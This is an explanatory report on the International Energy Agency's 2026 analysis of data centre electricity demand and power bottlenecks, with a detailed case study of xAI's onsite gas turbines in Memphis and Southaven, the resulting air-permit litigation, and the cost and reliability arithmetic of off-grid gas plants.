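# The scramble to power data centres, as assessed by the International Energy Agency in 2026

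## What the IEA reported and why power became scarce

A data centre is a building that houses servers, the computers on which companies store data, run online services, and train and operate artificial intelligence (AI). The servers run day and night, and they and their cooling equipment need a steady supply of electricity. In 2025 data centres worldwide used 17% more electricity than the year before, while electricity use as a whole grew by 3%. Meanwhile, developers of new sites found it harder to obtain grid connections, transformers and, if they wanted their own power plants, gas turbines.

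These findings come from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body in Paris that gathers energy data, publishes projections and advises governments. Governments created it after the 1973 oil shock, as its executive director, Fatih Birol, recalled in a statement printed in Nuclear Engineering International. It has 32 member countries, and its associated countries include China, India and Brazil.

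The IEA published its first special report on the subject, *Energy and AI*, in April 2025 and updated the analysis on 16 April 2026 in *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (Spencer, Singh and colleagues, 2026). The new report covers eleven questions about how much power data centres need, how operators get it and what AI may do to the energy sector. The phrase "scramble for solutions" comes from the press release of the same day, *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. In the report, Spencer and colleagues describe a wider scramble for "electricity, grid connections, manufacturing capacity, chips and capital", so power is one of several things in short supply. The report gives the view of IEA staff and does not bind member countries. Its outside reviewers included grid operators, independent researchers and people from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and the chip designer Nvidia. The company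 reviewers know the industry well and have a stake in how governments see it.

### Power, energy and the path to a server

A gigawatt (GW) measures power, the rate of supply at one moment, and a terawatt-hour (TWh) measures energy, the amount delivered over time. Statisticians count yearly consumption in terawatt-hours, while grid operators and equipment makers work in gigawatts because lines and transformers have to carry the peak load. A plant that runs at 1 GW for all 8,760 hours of a year delivers 8.76 TWh, so the 485 TWh that data centres used in 2025 correspond to an average draw of about 55 GW. The capacity that serves them is larger, because few sites run at full load all the time. Operators fill a new building with servers gradually, and many ask at first for a bigger grid connection than they need, so a site's actual peak is often uncertain, as the IEA noted.

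Electricity leaves a power plant through a transformer, which raises the voltage so that less energy is lost in the wires. Transmission lines carry the current to a substation near the data centre, where other transformers lower the voltage. On the site, the current passes through switchgear, the switches and breakers that route it and cut it off in a fault. It then passes through an uninterruptible power supply, whose batteries keep the servers running while backup generators start. Power supplies in or near each rack, the cabinet that holds the servers, convert the alternating current into the low-voltage direct current that chips use. A single missing transformer or unfinished line can keep a finished data centre idle.

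AI puts extra strain on the equipment that delivers power to servers. The power density of AI servers rose elevenfold between 2020 and 2025, and the IEA expects a further fourfold increase by 2027. A single rack, about the size of a large refrigerator, could then have the same peak demand as 65 households. Makers of transformers and power electronics will have to raise output to keep up, and a few suppliers, notably in China, provide critical inputs for some of these products.

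### Demand, and how the IEA projects it

Spencer and colleagues estimate that data centres consumed around 415 TWh in 2024 and 485 TWh, or slightly more than 1.5% of the world's electricity, in 2025. Consumption at AI-focused data centres, which have many servers built for training and running AI models, grew by 50% in 2025.

These figures are estimates based on patchy data. When the report came out, none of the four largest operators of very large data centres, known as hyperscalers (Amazon, Microsoft, Google's parent Alphabet, and Meta), had reported its electricity use for 2025. Together they used 110 TWh in 2024, about a quarter of the total and 20% more than the year before. That figure is also partly an estimate, because the IEA had to derive Amazon's share from figures on water demand.

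The growth came despite very fast gains in efficiency. According to the IEA, the energy used per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year. If every conventional internet search were a simple AI text query instead, the queries would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centres consume. But people are using AI more, and for more energy-intensive tasks. Generating video, or having an AI agent carry out a multi-step task, can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text answer. Cheaper computing also encourages more use, an effect economists call the Jevons paradox.

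The IEA projects data centres' electricity consumption from the number of servers that manufacturers ship to them. It uses the IT industry's shipment records and five-year forecasts, with the research firm Omdia as a main source. Models of this kind add each year's shipments to the stock of machines and subtract retirements. They then multiply the stock by the power each machine draws and the hours it runs, and add cooling and other overheads. The most important input is the number of accelerators shipped. These are specialised chips that perform many calculations in parallel for AI, and the best-known kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU).

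In the Base Case, the IEA's central projection, yearly accelerator shipments grow by a factor of 2.2 between 2025 and 2030. By then manufacturers add around 20 GW of accelerated servers a year, excluding cooling. Total data centre consumption rises from 485 TWh in 2025 to about 950 TWh in 2030, around 3% of the world's electricity. AI-focused sites use around 465 TWh of that, more than three times their 2025 level, and account for roughly two-thirds of the increase. The projection implies that growth in total consumption slows from 17% in 2025 to an average of about 14% a year through 2030. If it continued at 17%, the total would pass 1,060 TWh.

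The IEA counts servers rather than relying on developers' published plans because nobody expects companies to build everything they have planned. The pipeline, meaning all projects announced, in development or under construction, would at least double the world's installed data centre capacity if completed. By January 2026, large customers waiting for a grid connection in Texas had asked for more than two and a half times the state's record peak demand. In the Middle East, announced gigawatt-scale projects come to about ten times the region's entire installed capacity, so one cancellation could change the regional outlook. Governments have encouraged such plans. At least 37 US states offered tax incentives for data centres in late 2025, and the European Commission wants to triple the EU's capacity in five to seven years. In China, by contrast, senior officials have warned against overinvestment,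 and many projects have been cancelled.

Server shipments are firmer evidence than announcements because someone has paid for the servers. However, the method relies on the IT industry's own expectations for the next five years, and shipments will overstate electricity consumption if chips arrive faster than the grid connections needed to run them. The IEA accounts for energy bottlenecks in its Base Case, but their effect is harder to estimate than the number of servers shipped.

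### What is in short supply

A developer can build a data centre in about one to two years, but most of the electrical equipment and permissions take longer. The table shows the waits that Spencer and colleagues reported, some of them from the consultancy Wood Mackenzie.

| What the site needs | What it is for | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers | Changing voltage between the grid and the site | 2 to 3 years on average |
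| Gas turbines | Driving the generators of a gas-fired power plant | Around 5 years |
| Grid connection | Permission and physical capacity to draw power from the grid | Up to 5 to 10 years in many jurisdictions |

Some of these waits can overlap, so a site's opening date depends on the longest one. A developer who orders everything on the same day may have a finished building in the second year, transformers in the third and no grid connection until the end of the decade or later. A developer who builds a private gas plant avoids the wait for the grid but has to wait for a turbine instead, and turbine orders rose by 70% in 2025.

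The grid connection takes longest because the grid operator has to study whether the system can safely absorb each new load and which lines or substations need upgrading. Requests wait in a connection queue. New power plants need similar studies, so a surge in data centre applications adds to the work of planning staff who already had long lists of wind, solar and battery projects.

Industry, appliances, cooling and electric vehicles are also pushing up electricity demand. In its 2026 mid-year forecast, *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*, the IEA expected world consumption to rise from 28,600 TWh in 2025 to 30,700 TWh in 2027. Data centres account for slightly less than 10% of the growth in global demand to 2030 in the Base Case. Much of the remaining growth requires the same transformers and lines. Supply is tightest where data centres cluster, because a single site can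 need as much power as a town, and developers want it within a couple of years.

Chips are also scarce, for reasons outside the energy sector. AI accelerators need high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor very quickly. The leading GPU systems held less than 150 gigabytes of it in 2023 and should hold more than 1,000 by 2027. Each gigabyte takes three times as much silicon wafer capacity to make as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. Memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, and manufacturers' stocks fell from almost four months' supply to around three weeks' by late 2025. A new chip factory takes about two years to start operating, so the IEA expects the shortage to last until at least the end of 2027.

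War in the Middle East also put chip production at risk by disrupting the supply of helium. Chipmakers use helium to cool their machines and keep them free of contamination, and for advanced chips they have no substitute that works as well. Qatar supplied about a third of the world's helium before strikes damaged its plants in 2026 and the partial closure of the Strait of Hormuz cut off shipping routes. South Korea and Taiwan, which make most advanced chips, had bought more than half of their helium from the Gulf. When the IEA wrote, chipmakers were meeting their needs from stocks and other suppliers.

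Local opposition stops some projects that have everything else they need. Residents object to the environmental effects of data centres and fear higher electricity bills. Data Center Watch, which tracks such disputes, counted 20 US projects, with an estimated investment of USD 98 billion, that were blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025. The count includes projects that were only delayed, so it overstates what opponents have prevented for good. The IEA puts the cost of cutting-edge AI sites at USD 40,000 to 50,000 per kilowatt, including the computers. At that price, USD 98 billion would pay for 2 to 2.5 GW, a noticeable amount compared with the roughly 20 GW of accelerated servers added worldwide per year by 2030 in the Base Case. The industry can also lose its tax breaks because of opposition.

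The last constraint is money. The IEA's growth estimates imply USD 3.9 trillion of investment in data centres between 2026 and 2030. Leading hyperscalers and "neo-clouds", newer companies that rent out AI computing, announced capital spending of USD 715 billion for 2026, 75% more than in 2025. The entire US energy sector invested slightly less than USD 600 billion in 2024. Until recently, the hyperscalers paid for nearly everything out of the cash their businesses earned. The 2026 plans absorb almost all of that cash, and AI companies had already issued around USD 200 billion of debt in 2025.

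The pace of building depends on whether investors keep lending, and by early 2026 they had become less enthusiastic. The market value of neo-clouds rose by 110% between March and October 2025, but almost all of that gain was gone by February 2026. The value of hyperscalers and chip designers stagnated over the same months, while that of chip manufacturers kept rising. This is consistent with investors doubting the returns on AI but still believing that its components are scarce. The uncertainty makes planning difficult for power companies, which have to decide now on plants and lines that will last for decades, for customers who could scale back their plans if the bond market changes.

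### What the bottlenecks do to the projections

The IEA presents three other cases alongside its Base Case. In the Lift-Off Case, people adopt AI faster, and manufacturers, governments and grid operators clear the bottlenecks over time. In the 2025 version of this case, consumption tripled by 2030. In the Headwinds Case, adoption is slower, companies struggle to earn money from AI and cut investment, and local constraints and electricity supply problems delay sites. High interest rates or trade restrictions could have a similar effect. The High Efficiency Case has the same demand for AI services as the Base Case, but smaller and better-designed models meet it with less electricity.

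In 2026 the IEA left its central projection for 2030 about where it had been, despite booming investment and longer project pipelines, and concluded that Lift-Off now lies closer to the Base Case in the years before 2030. The reason is the limited supply of memory. Analysts estimate that current production of high-bandwidth memory can support at most about 25 GW of AI-ready servers a year through 2027, and the Base Case already has capacity growing at broadly that rate. Even if demand were stronger, capacity could grow little faster until new factories open. The additional servers will then need sites with power, and a developer who applies for a grid connection in 2027 may well not have it by 2030.

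The lower cases, Headwinds and High Efficiency, also now diverge from the Base Case somewhat later than in the 2025 report, because so much investment is already under way and energy-hungry uses such as AI agents have spread. The range of outcomes for the next few years has therefore narrowed from both sides. It widens after 2030, when the physical limits ease, and Spencer and colleagues think consumption could then be higher than expected. The narrow range is only as reliable as the estimates of memory output and connection times behind it. A sudden loss of confidence among lenders could still push consumption below the Base Case before 2030, since no physical limit prevents a shortfall.

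The IEA returned to the subject in its annual flagship report, the World Energy Outlook, on 19 November 2026. The relevant projection is the IEA's *The Stated Policies Scenario* (2026), which includes policies that governments have firmly developed, even if they are not yet in force, and leaves out pledges without such backing, as Evans explained in *IEA: 'Largest energy shock in history' is 'turbocharging' electrification* (2026). In this scenario, data centres use roughly 1,000 TWh a year by 2030, about 5% above the April figure, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy consumption could double by 2030 straining grids, IEA warns* (2026). The difference is too small to count as a change of view, because the number is so round and the scenario was built for the whole energy system. Evans also noted that the main scenarios as a whole changed little from the year before, despite the energy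 crisis that followed the closure of Hormuz.

Kitson (2026), in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, reported that the IEA's Outlook expects natural gas to supply around 60% of the electricity for US data centres by 2030 and coal to supply nearly half of the electricity for AI data centres in China, while renewables meet around 70% of data centres' needs in the European Union. Emissions rise by 70% as consumption doubles, so if both figures start from the same year, each unit of electricity will cause about 15% less carbon dioxide than today. In April, the IEA had projected that emissions would double to around 350 million tonnes in 2035, about 2% of global power-sector emissions that year.

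Forecasters outside the IEA also expect growth to continue well past 2030. *Powering the Data Center Boom*, published on 11 November 2026 by Bloomberg's energy research service, BloombergNEF, says data centre electricity demand is likely to quadruple by 2035 and reach 7% of the world total. It also found that grid constraints in the United States and Europe are delaying connections and projects.

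### The responses and the IEA's advice

The IEA lists many responses. Developers, mostly in the United States, plan onsite generation, which means building power plants at the data centres themselves. Nearly all of these plants would be gas-fired, and some are intended as bridge power until a grid connection arrives. Developers also install batteries to smooth rapid swings in AI servers' power use. Technology companies buy wind and solar power through power purchase agreements (PPAs), long-term contracts with a particular generator, usually at a set price. They also back nuclear power and advanced geothermal energy, which taps underground heat. For small modular reactors (SMRs), factory-made units of up to about 300 megawatts, they mostly sign conditional offtake agreements, which commit them to buy the output only if the plant is built and meets agreed terms. Grid operators are tightening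 the requirements for joining their connection queues. Some offer non-firm connections, which they can usually grant sooner but may restrict at certain hours. Some reward demand response, in which customers reduce or shift their use on request. Regulators and utilities can set large-load tariffs, special terms and prices for very large customers, so that these customers pay for the new lines and plants they make necessary.

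Birol said that AI, while "still an energy taker", is "also becoming an energy maker", according to the IEA press release. He was referring to the money and orders that technology companies bring to new reactors, flexible data centres and long-duration storage, though the sector still takes far more power from the grid than it supplies.

For governments, the IEA set out three principles:

- They should manage the pipeline of data centres and investment in the power system together, with better-run queues, quicker permits, more disclosure from technology companies and a fair division of costs.
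- They should reward flexibility, for example by giving faster connections to data centres that accept limits at certain hours or put their batteries and generators at the grid's service.
- They should remove the obstacles that keep energy companies from using AI themselves, such as a shortage of digital skills and of usable data.

The first two directly concern the scarcity of power. The third is about what the energy sector might gain in return, and would do little to shorten the wait for transformers.

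The agency has taken the first two further in separate work on fitting data centres into power systems. It planned a report that would give policymakers a toolkit covering connection and permitting, the efficiency and flexibility of data centres, grid modernisation, and new technologies and types of contract, along with data on the supply chains for powering data centres. The IEA's *Powering Artificial Intelligence* (2026) appears to be that report. It has a narrower subject than the April report, which also covered robots, economic growth and energy companies' use of AI.

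## Gas plants built at the data centre

When the IEA wrote in April 2026, the largest data centre that had relied mainly on its own power plant was Colossus in south-west Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. According to Spencer and colleagues, xAI installed more than 400 megawatts (MW) of gas turbines in 2024 and 2025 as bridge power. It cut them back once a 150 MW grid connection came online, with 150 MW of batteries as backup. Musk's SpaceX bought xAI in 2026 and now calls its AI arm SpaceXAI.

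Colossus is good evidence that onsite gas can be quick, because xAI had its computers running while it waited for the grid. When the grid connection came, it had much less capacity than the turbine fleet, and xAI kept 15 turbines under a permanent permit. The company had started the first turbines before it had an air permit, which led to disputes in two states.

### The dispute over air permits

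The US Clean Air Act requires anyone building a major source of pollution to get a permit before construction. The permit limits emissions and usually requires pollution controls. At Colossus, xAI ran as many as 35 turbines from about June 2024 without a permit or controls on smog-forming emissions, according to E&E News' *Musk's xAI gets air permit for Memphis supercomputer*. The county health department allowed this under an exemption that lasts 364 days, and in July 2025 it issued a permit for the 15 permanent turbines.

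The civil rights organisation NAACP and the group Young, Gifted & Green appealed, arguing that the temporary turbines had run illegally and that the permit for the permanent ones should therefore wait. The county's Air Pollution Control Board rejected the appeal by six votes to one on 15 December 2025, the Tri-State Defender reported. xAI's lawyer told the board that the law on temporary turbines was "clear as mud". Lawyers for the health department said the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had told it that such turbines needed no permit. According to the Memphis Flyer, xAI's lawyers also cited public monitoring data and a city study that found no dangerous pollutants in three neighbourhoods. Such general readings do not isolate what one plant adds to the air. xAI told the television station WREG that it had taken all the temporary turbines at the site out of service by the time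 of the decision.

A month later the EPA published new emission standards for gas turbines, with a separate category for temporary ones. The category covers turbines that burn up to 850 million British thermal units (MBtu) of fuel an hour, enough to generate about 100 MW of electricity at 40% efficiency. A turbine that stays longer than 24 months loses its temporary status retroactively, for the entire time it has run, according to the EPA (2026). The agency also exempted portable turbines that qualify as "nonroad engines". Operators cannot use this exemption until the EPA adopts further standards for such turbines, according to Trinity Consultants' *EPA Finalizes NSPS KKKKa*.

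Both sides welcomed the rule. Campaigners quoted by the NAACP took it as confirmation that companies had never been free to run gas turbines without a permit. The law firm Clark Hill told clients in *EPA’s New Turbine Rules Provide Air Permitting Relief for Data Centers* (2026) that the rule significantly reduces permit obligations for certain data centre turbines. The two readings are compatible because the relief goes to turbines that have a permit as temporary machines, or that meet a definition the EPA has yet to write. A company therefore gains little by leaving a turbine on its trailer and not applying for a permit.

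For its next data centre, Colossus 2, xAI placed the turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. The state's environmental regulator told the company in July 2025 that the turbines would be exempt because each sat on a trailer and would stay for less than 12 months. According to *xAI Citizen Suit Tests Clean Air Act Claims* (Jones, 2026), the NAACP sued on 14 April 2026, alleging that xAI had installed at least 27 turbines without permits between August and December 2025, with a combined capacity of at least 495 MW. The NAACP wants the court to order pollution controls and impose penalties of up to USD 124,426 a day for each violation.

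The plant kept growing after the suit. By May it had 33 turbines, according to *NAACP Asks Court for Emergency Action to Stop Illegal Air Pollution*, a statement from Earthjustice, one of the legal groups representing the NAACP. Stanciuc (2026) then reported in *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* that regulators' emails showed 59, about twice as many as the company had admitted. In July the regulator counted 69, and the plant's capacity had reached about 1,775 MW, according to Gaffney in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*. That is around four times the size of the IEA's Tennessee example.

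Earthjustice calculated that 33 turbines could emit 2,508 tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides, 236 tons of fine particles and 25 tons of formaldehyde a year. The alleged totals later rose to more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and 47 tons of formaldehyde, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*. These are the plaintiffs' estimates, and actual emissions depend on how hard xAI runs the turbines. The Memphis area already fails federal smog standards, so regulators have little room to allow more pollution. Gaffney described a constant drone in nearby homes that a USD 7 million sound wall did little to muffle.

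At the end of July, xAI agreed with the regulator to remove all 69 temporary turbines by 2027 (Nguyen, 2026, *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027*). It was building a permanent plant to replace them, according to Memphis Flyer's *SpaceXAI To Begin Removing Temporary Turbines at Southaven Site* (2026). It had removed 11 by August (The Daily Memphian, *SpaceXAI removes 11 controversial turbines from Southaven*).

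In June the US Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the NAACP's lawsuit against xAI, arguing that cutting the power to Colossus 2 would threaten AI innovation and national security. Judge Debra Brown refused on 19 October. The department then filed its own claim, asking the court to declare that the government can end the case, Moltzen (2026) reported in *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*. On 30 October the judge also refused xAI's request to dismiss the suit. She accepted that the state regulator had told the company about the exemption, but held that the court was not bound by the regulator's view and that the turbines are not exempt as "mobile sources", Stan (2026) reported in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*. The court has yet to decide whether xAI broke the law, but other developers now have reason to doubt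 that putting turbines on trailers and getting a letter from a state agency will protect them.

The permanent plant has fared better. Mississippi's permit board upheld its decision to allow 41 permanent turbines after a hearing on 9 and 10 November 2026, according to *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven* (Ireland, 2026). The NAACP had argued that the board should have made xAI pay for emission cuts at other nearby polluters because the area exceeds the smog limits.

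SpaceX has gone further than any other developer with private gas plants, but it is also spending heavily to connect to the grid. On 29 November Musk wrote that a 500-kilovolt link between Colossus 2 and the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the region's federally owned utility, would supply "almost a gigawatt of additional power". Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026) found no confirmation of that figure. The only TVA approval on record, from August, was for a load of more than 100 MW, and the city utility supplied less than 160 MW to xAI's two Memphis campuses together. A day later The Daily Memphian's *SpacesXSI connected to the TVA grid* reported that the site and TVA were officially linked. The connection seems to exist, but only Musk has said how much power it will carry. TVA said the company would build the lines and transformers itself. For a third site, in Arizona, SpaceX says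 it would pay for USD 3.6 billion of grid upgrades.

### Machines and ways of using them

Most onsite projects use aeroderivative gas turbines or large reciprocating engines. An aeroderivative turbine is a jet engine adapted to drive a generator. It reaches full output about five minutes after starting and can then change its output by around half its capacity each minute. A reciprocating engine burns gas in cylinders to move pistons, as a car engine does, and the pistons turn the generator. Both types produce a lot of power for the space they occupy and come in modules that developers can add one at a time. Neither can respond quickly enough when the load from AI servers swings within fractions of a second, so onsite plants also need batteries.

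Fuel cells turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction, without a flame. Some developers choose them where limits on noise and air pollution are strict. A few projects include solar panels, wind turbines or geothermal wells.

The same machines can play different roles. A developer who uses them as bridge power may keep them for backup after switching to the grid, or run them when the grid operator needs help. In a hybrid arrangement, onsite generation and batteries work alongside a grid connection from the start. A permanent off-grid plant remains the data centre's only source of power. Other developers build new data centres next to power plants that already have a grid connection, including nuclear stations.

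A plant's role affects its cost more than the choice of machine does. An operator with even a modest grid connection can draw on it when a turbine fails, while an operator without one has to buy every spare unit. The owner of a bridge plant has to recover its cost within a few years or find another use for the machines. Renting units avoids part of that risk, and operators can remove trailer-mounted ones when the grid connection arrives, as xAI is now doing.

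### The pipeline and the view from satellites

Spencer and colleagues count around 5.6 GW of onsite gas capacity under construction for data centres, more than 70 GW in development and another 21 GW proposed. Nearly all of it is in the United States. The totals are different elsewhere in their report and in slides that the IEA's Natalie Kauf presented in June.

| Total | What it covers |
|---|---|
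| Over 100 GW | Planned onsite gas capacity worldwide, from announcement to construction, with about 13 GW outside the United States |
| About 97 GW | The sum of the 5.6 GW, 70 GW and 21 GW |
| Over 75 GW | The same projects without the 21 GW of proposals |
| 50 GW | 63 power plants that analysts could follow by satellite |
| 47 GW | US projects "under active development" or "proposed", in the June slides |

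The first two totals differ slightly, probably because they date from different years. Both come from Global Energy Monitor, which keeps a database of power projects, but the IEA took the breakdown by stage from the 2025 data and the larger total from the 2026 data. The 47 GW in *Powering the Digital Economy* (Kauf, 2026) is harder to explain. Counting only US plants doesn't account for it, because subtracting the 13 GW elsewhere from the worldwide total still leaves nearly 90 GW. The slide most likely shows the US part of the satellite sample, which is close to 50 GW. The IEA's summary of its report also pairs a chart of the US pipeline with the satellite results.

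The satellite images are the best check on developers' announcements because construction is hard to fake. Analysts compared images of the 63 plants from February 2025 and February 2026. In February 2025, developers had not started work on nearly 90% of the capacity. They had begun preparing the site for 1%, had put up visible structures for 6% and had nearly completed 5%. A year later, the share without any work had fallen to 75%, while site preparation had risen to 10% and visible structures to 11%.

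The completed share was the same as a year earlier. Projects totalling about 7 GW broke ground during the year, while completed capacity stayed at around 2.5 GW. The growing pipeline had therefore delivered very little electricity so far. This does not mean that projects are failing, because a year is a short time to build a power plant.

More than 25 GW of the pipeline could not be tracked by satellite, and those projects may be further behind, since early projects often have no definite site to photograph. Images also cannot show whether a developer has ordered turbines, which matters more than earthworks when the wait for a turbine is about five years. Trailer-mounted units, however, can arrive within months, and their sites never look like conventional building sites. Southaven's 1,775 MW would have made up most of the completed capacity in the sample.

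### Why an onsite plant needs spare turbines

Data centres typically aim to have power between 99.999% and 99.9999% of the time, which allows about five minutes of interruption a year at the lower target and half a minute at the higher one. Grids in advanced economies fail for a few minutes a year at best, and for five to ten hours in weaker areas. A site on the grid uses batteries and backup generators to cover these outages.

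A gas turbine is available for only 85% to 95% of the year because of breakdowns and maintenance. An off-grid plant therefore needs an overbuild, meaning more capacity than the load requires. Spencer and colleagues estimate that a 1 GW data centre needs roughly 1.3 to 1.7 GW of capacity or more, which the IEA summarises as an overbuild of 30% to 70%.

Such figures can be calculated from the availability of one turbine, *a*, and the number installed, *N*. If the data centre always draws 1 GW and each turbine produces 50 MW, 20 turbines must run at any moment. If turbines fail independently, the probability that exactly *k* of them are available is C(*N*, *k*) × *a*^*k* × (1 − *a*)^(*N* − *k*), where C(*N*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* turbines out of *N*. Summing this over every *k* from 20 to *N* gives the share of the year in which the plant can carry the full load.

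If a plant needs 20 turbines to carry its load and has no spares, all 20 are ready only 36% of the time when each has 95% availability. With 27 turbines, the plant carries the load 99.996% of the time, and with 28, more than 99.999% of the time. At 85% availability, 35 turbines fall just short of 99.999% and 36 reach it.

| Unit size | Availability | Units installed | Total capacity | Expected shortfall per year |
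|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 MW | 95% | 26 | 1.3 GW | About 2 hours |
| 50 MW | 95% | 28 | 1.4 GW | 3 minutes |
| 50 MW | 85% | 34 | 1.7 GW | 24 minutes |
| 50 MW | 85% | 36 | 1.8 GW | 2.5 minutes |
| 200 MW | 95% | 10 | 2.0 GW | 1.5 minutes |

With 50 MW turbines, the 99.999% target requires an overbuild of 40% or 80%, depending on availability. The IEA's figures of 30% and 70% correspond to plants with slightly longer interruptions, within the range of grids. Its other results fit the same arithmetic. Spencer and colleagues found that a fall in availability from 95% to 85% raises the necessary capacity by 25% to 45%, and going from 28 turbines to 36 is a rise of 29%, which is within that range. They also found that smaller units need less reserve. Five 200 MW turbines would carry the load, but losing one removes a fifth of the supply, so the plant needs ten.

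The weakest assumption is that turbines fail independently of one another. Turbines on one site often share a gas pipeline, and if it fails, they all stop, however many spares there are. A one-hour interruption would use up more than the downtime allowed over eleven years under the 99.999% target. A cold spell, a control fault or a defect common to one model could also stop several machines at once. Developers can guard against a loss of gas with turbines that also burn liquid fuel from tanks on the site, or with separate diesel generators, but both add cost and need their own permits.

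Other simplifications make the calculation too pessimistic. The formula treats maintenance as random, but operators can spread it over the year and avoid the hours of highest demand. It also assumes a constant full load, but the very large sites examined by the Electric Power Research Institute, a US research organisation, used 75% of their grid-connected capacity on average, Spencer and colleagues report. Operators that can postpone some computing need even fewer spare turbines, and batteries can cover a short gap while another turbine starts. The 30% to 70% range is best read as applying to sites that match the grid's reliability with turbines alone.

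### Turbine orders, fuel and cost

Worldwide turbine orders rose 70% in 2025 to their highest level in 25 years. Data centres were only part of the reason. Buyers outside the United States placed nearly 60% of the orders, and in most of their countries data centres had little influence on electricity demand. US buyers ordered about 54 GW, and the IEA could trace around 10% of that, or some 5 GW, directly to data centres. Another 24 GW went to states where data centres use a lot of electricity or are growing fast, so utilities there may have been ordering partly to serve them. But orders also rose sharply in states with few data centres, as companies brought factories back to the United States and more of the economy switched to electricity.

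If 54 GW was slightly more than 40% of the market, worldwide orders came to roughly 130 GW. The leading manufacturers can make 50 to 60 GW a year, so customers ordered more than two years' output in one year. Companies that fear a shortage order early to secure a slot, which lengthens the queue. The manufacturers are expanding, but new capacity will take time. *The IEA Weighs in*, a commentary by a reviewer of the agency's 2025 report, describes them as cautious and forecasts modest growth at existing factories. They have reason to be cautious, because some of today's orders may be duplicates or speculative, and a new factory would need orders long after the rush to recover its cost.

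Turbine prices have risen along with waiting times. Spencer and colleagues assume a capital cost of USD 2,500 per kilowatt for a 50 MW turbine and USD 1,650 for a 200 MW one. At these prices, 28 small turbines cost USD 3.5 billion and ten large ones cost USD 3.3 billion, so the large turbines' lower price per kilowatt roughly offsets the cost of their extra reserve capacity. Poor availability adds more to the cost, because it requires eight additional small turbines that cost another USD 1 billion and stand idle for most of the year.

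These costs raise the levelised cost of electricity, which is the average cost of each megawatt-hour (MWh) over a plant's life, including construction and finance. The IEA estimates it at roughly USD 180 to 220 per MWh in the United States, assuming 85% availability. Large industrial customers in states such as Texas and Louisiana can pay as little as USD 60 per MWh for grid power. Even with 95% availability and cheap gas, onsite power costs more than the typical grid price in much of the country. In Europe, the IEA estimates a cost of USD 190 to 300 per MWh, compared with an average industrial price of USD 150.

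Gas prices explain much of the difference between the continents. At 40% efficiency, a turbine burns about 8.5 MBtu of gas for each MWh. That gas costs USD 34 at the US price of around USD 4 per MBtu, and USD 102 at Europe's 2025 average of around USD 12. The European fuel cost alone is more than some US customers pay for delivered electricity. Equipment therefore accounts for most of the US figure, while the cost of running a European plant would also depend heavily on the gas market. In some regions, pipelines lack the capacity to supply a new customer of this size, so developers who avoid the wait for a grid connection have to wait for a pipeline instead.

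An onsite plant also usually emits more carbon dioxide than a grid with a mixed supply. Burning gas releases about 53 kilograms per MBtu, so a turbine at 40% efficiency emits around 0.45 tonnes per MWh. Powering a 1 GW data centre with an average load of 70% from such a plant would emit about 2.8 million tonnes a year. The larger gas plants that utilities build can be much more efficient because they use the turbine's exhaust heat to make steam for a second generator, and developers who choose small, quick machines give up part of that efficiency gain.

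### Does onsite gas save time?

Developers accept expensive electricity because an idle data centre costs them more. Costa Samaras, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told Gaffney that companies want to go as fast as possible because every day offline could lose them revenue. The energy-data firm Cleanview estimates that an AI data centre can earn USD 10 to 12 million a year for each megawatt.

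The IEA's own cost figures support the developers on this point. A 1 GW site with an average load of 70% uses about 6.1 TWh a year, so paying USD 180 to 220 per MWh instead of USD 60 adds USD 0.7 to 1 billion to its annual costs. Opening one year earlier would bring in as much revenue as ten or more years of the more expensive power would cost. The turbines are also a modest part of the budget, since 36 of them cost USD 4.5 billion, about a tenth of the cost of a cutting-edge 1 GW site with its computers.

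This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of opening early, because much of the revenue has to pay for chips that lose value quickly. A developer who waits also spends later and can buy newer chips. Cleanview's estimate depends on strong demand for AI computing, which investors had begun to question by early 2026. Even if only a tenth of the revenue were profit, opening a year or two early would still earn enough to cover one or two years of expensive power from a bridge plant. The case is much weaker for a plant that runs off-grid for 20 years.

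The IEA is more doubtful about the speed of onsite gas plants than about their cost. The five-year wait for a new turbine can be as long as the wait for a grid connection, and onsite plants also need air permits, construction crews and often a new gas pipeline. Spencer and colleagues conclude that building one may be no faster than waiting for the grid. Modular turbines are meant to let developers add capacity as the building fills with servers, but a long queue can force them to order all the turbines at the start.

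The IEA and the developers can both be right, because the IEA is describing the whole industry and each developer is describing only its own site. A company that already holds a place in a manufacturer's queue, or can rent turbines, may open years ahead of its grid connection. According to the NAACP, xAI installed 27 turbines in Southaven in about five months. Fifty companies could not do the same at once, because there are not enough spare turbines to rent. The later ones would have to join the queue for new machines, so each developer saves less time as more of them choose this route.

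The Southaven case adds a legal limit to the physical one. xAI moved quickly partly because it installed turbines without waiting for a permit. If courts elsewhere follow Judge Brown, developers will have to go through months of permit review and appeal before starting their first turbine. The EPA's category for temporary turbines may shorten that wait, though opponents can still challenge individual permits. A fast utility, or a developer willing to pay for lines and substations, can also shorten the wait for a grid connection. Colossus 2 got its TVA connection about 15 months after the first turbines arrived.

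### Testing the estimate for 2030

Spencer and colleagues expect onsite gas capacity for data centres to reach 15 to 27 GW worldwide by 2030. Because this includes spare capacity, it could serve 9 to 20 GW of demand. The spare capacity equals about 67% of demand at the low end and 35% at the high end, so the range reflects uncertainty about how reliable the turbines will be as well as how much will be built. In the United States, onsite projects would cover 6% to 13% of the growth in data centre capacity. The IEA thus assumes that at least three-quarters of today's pipeline will not be running by the end of the decade.

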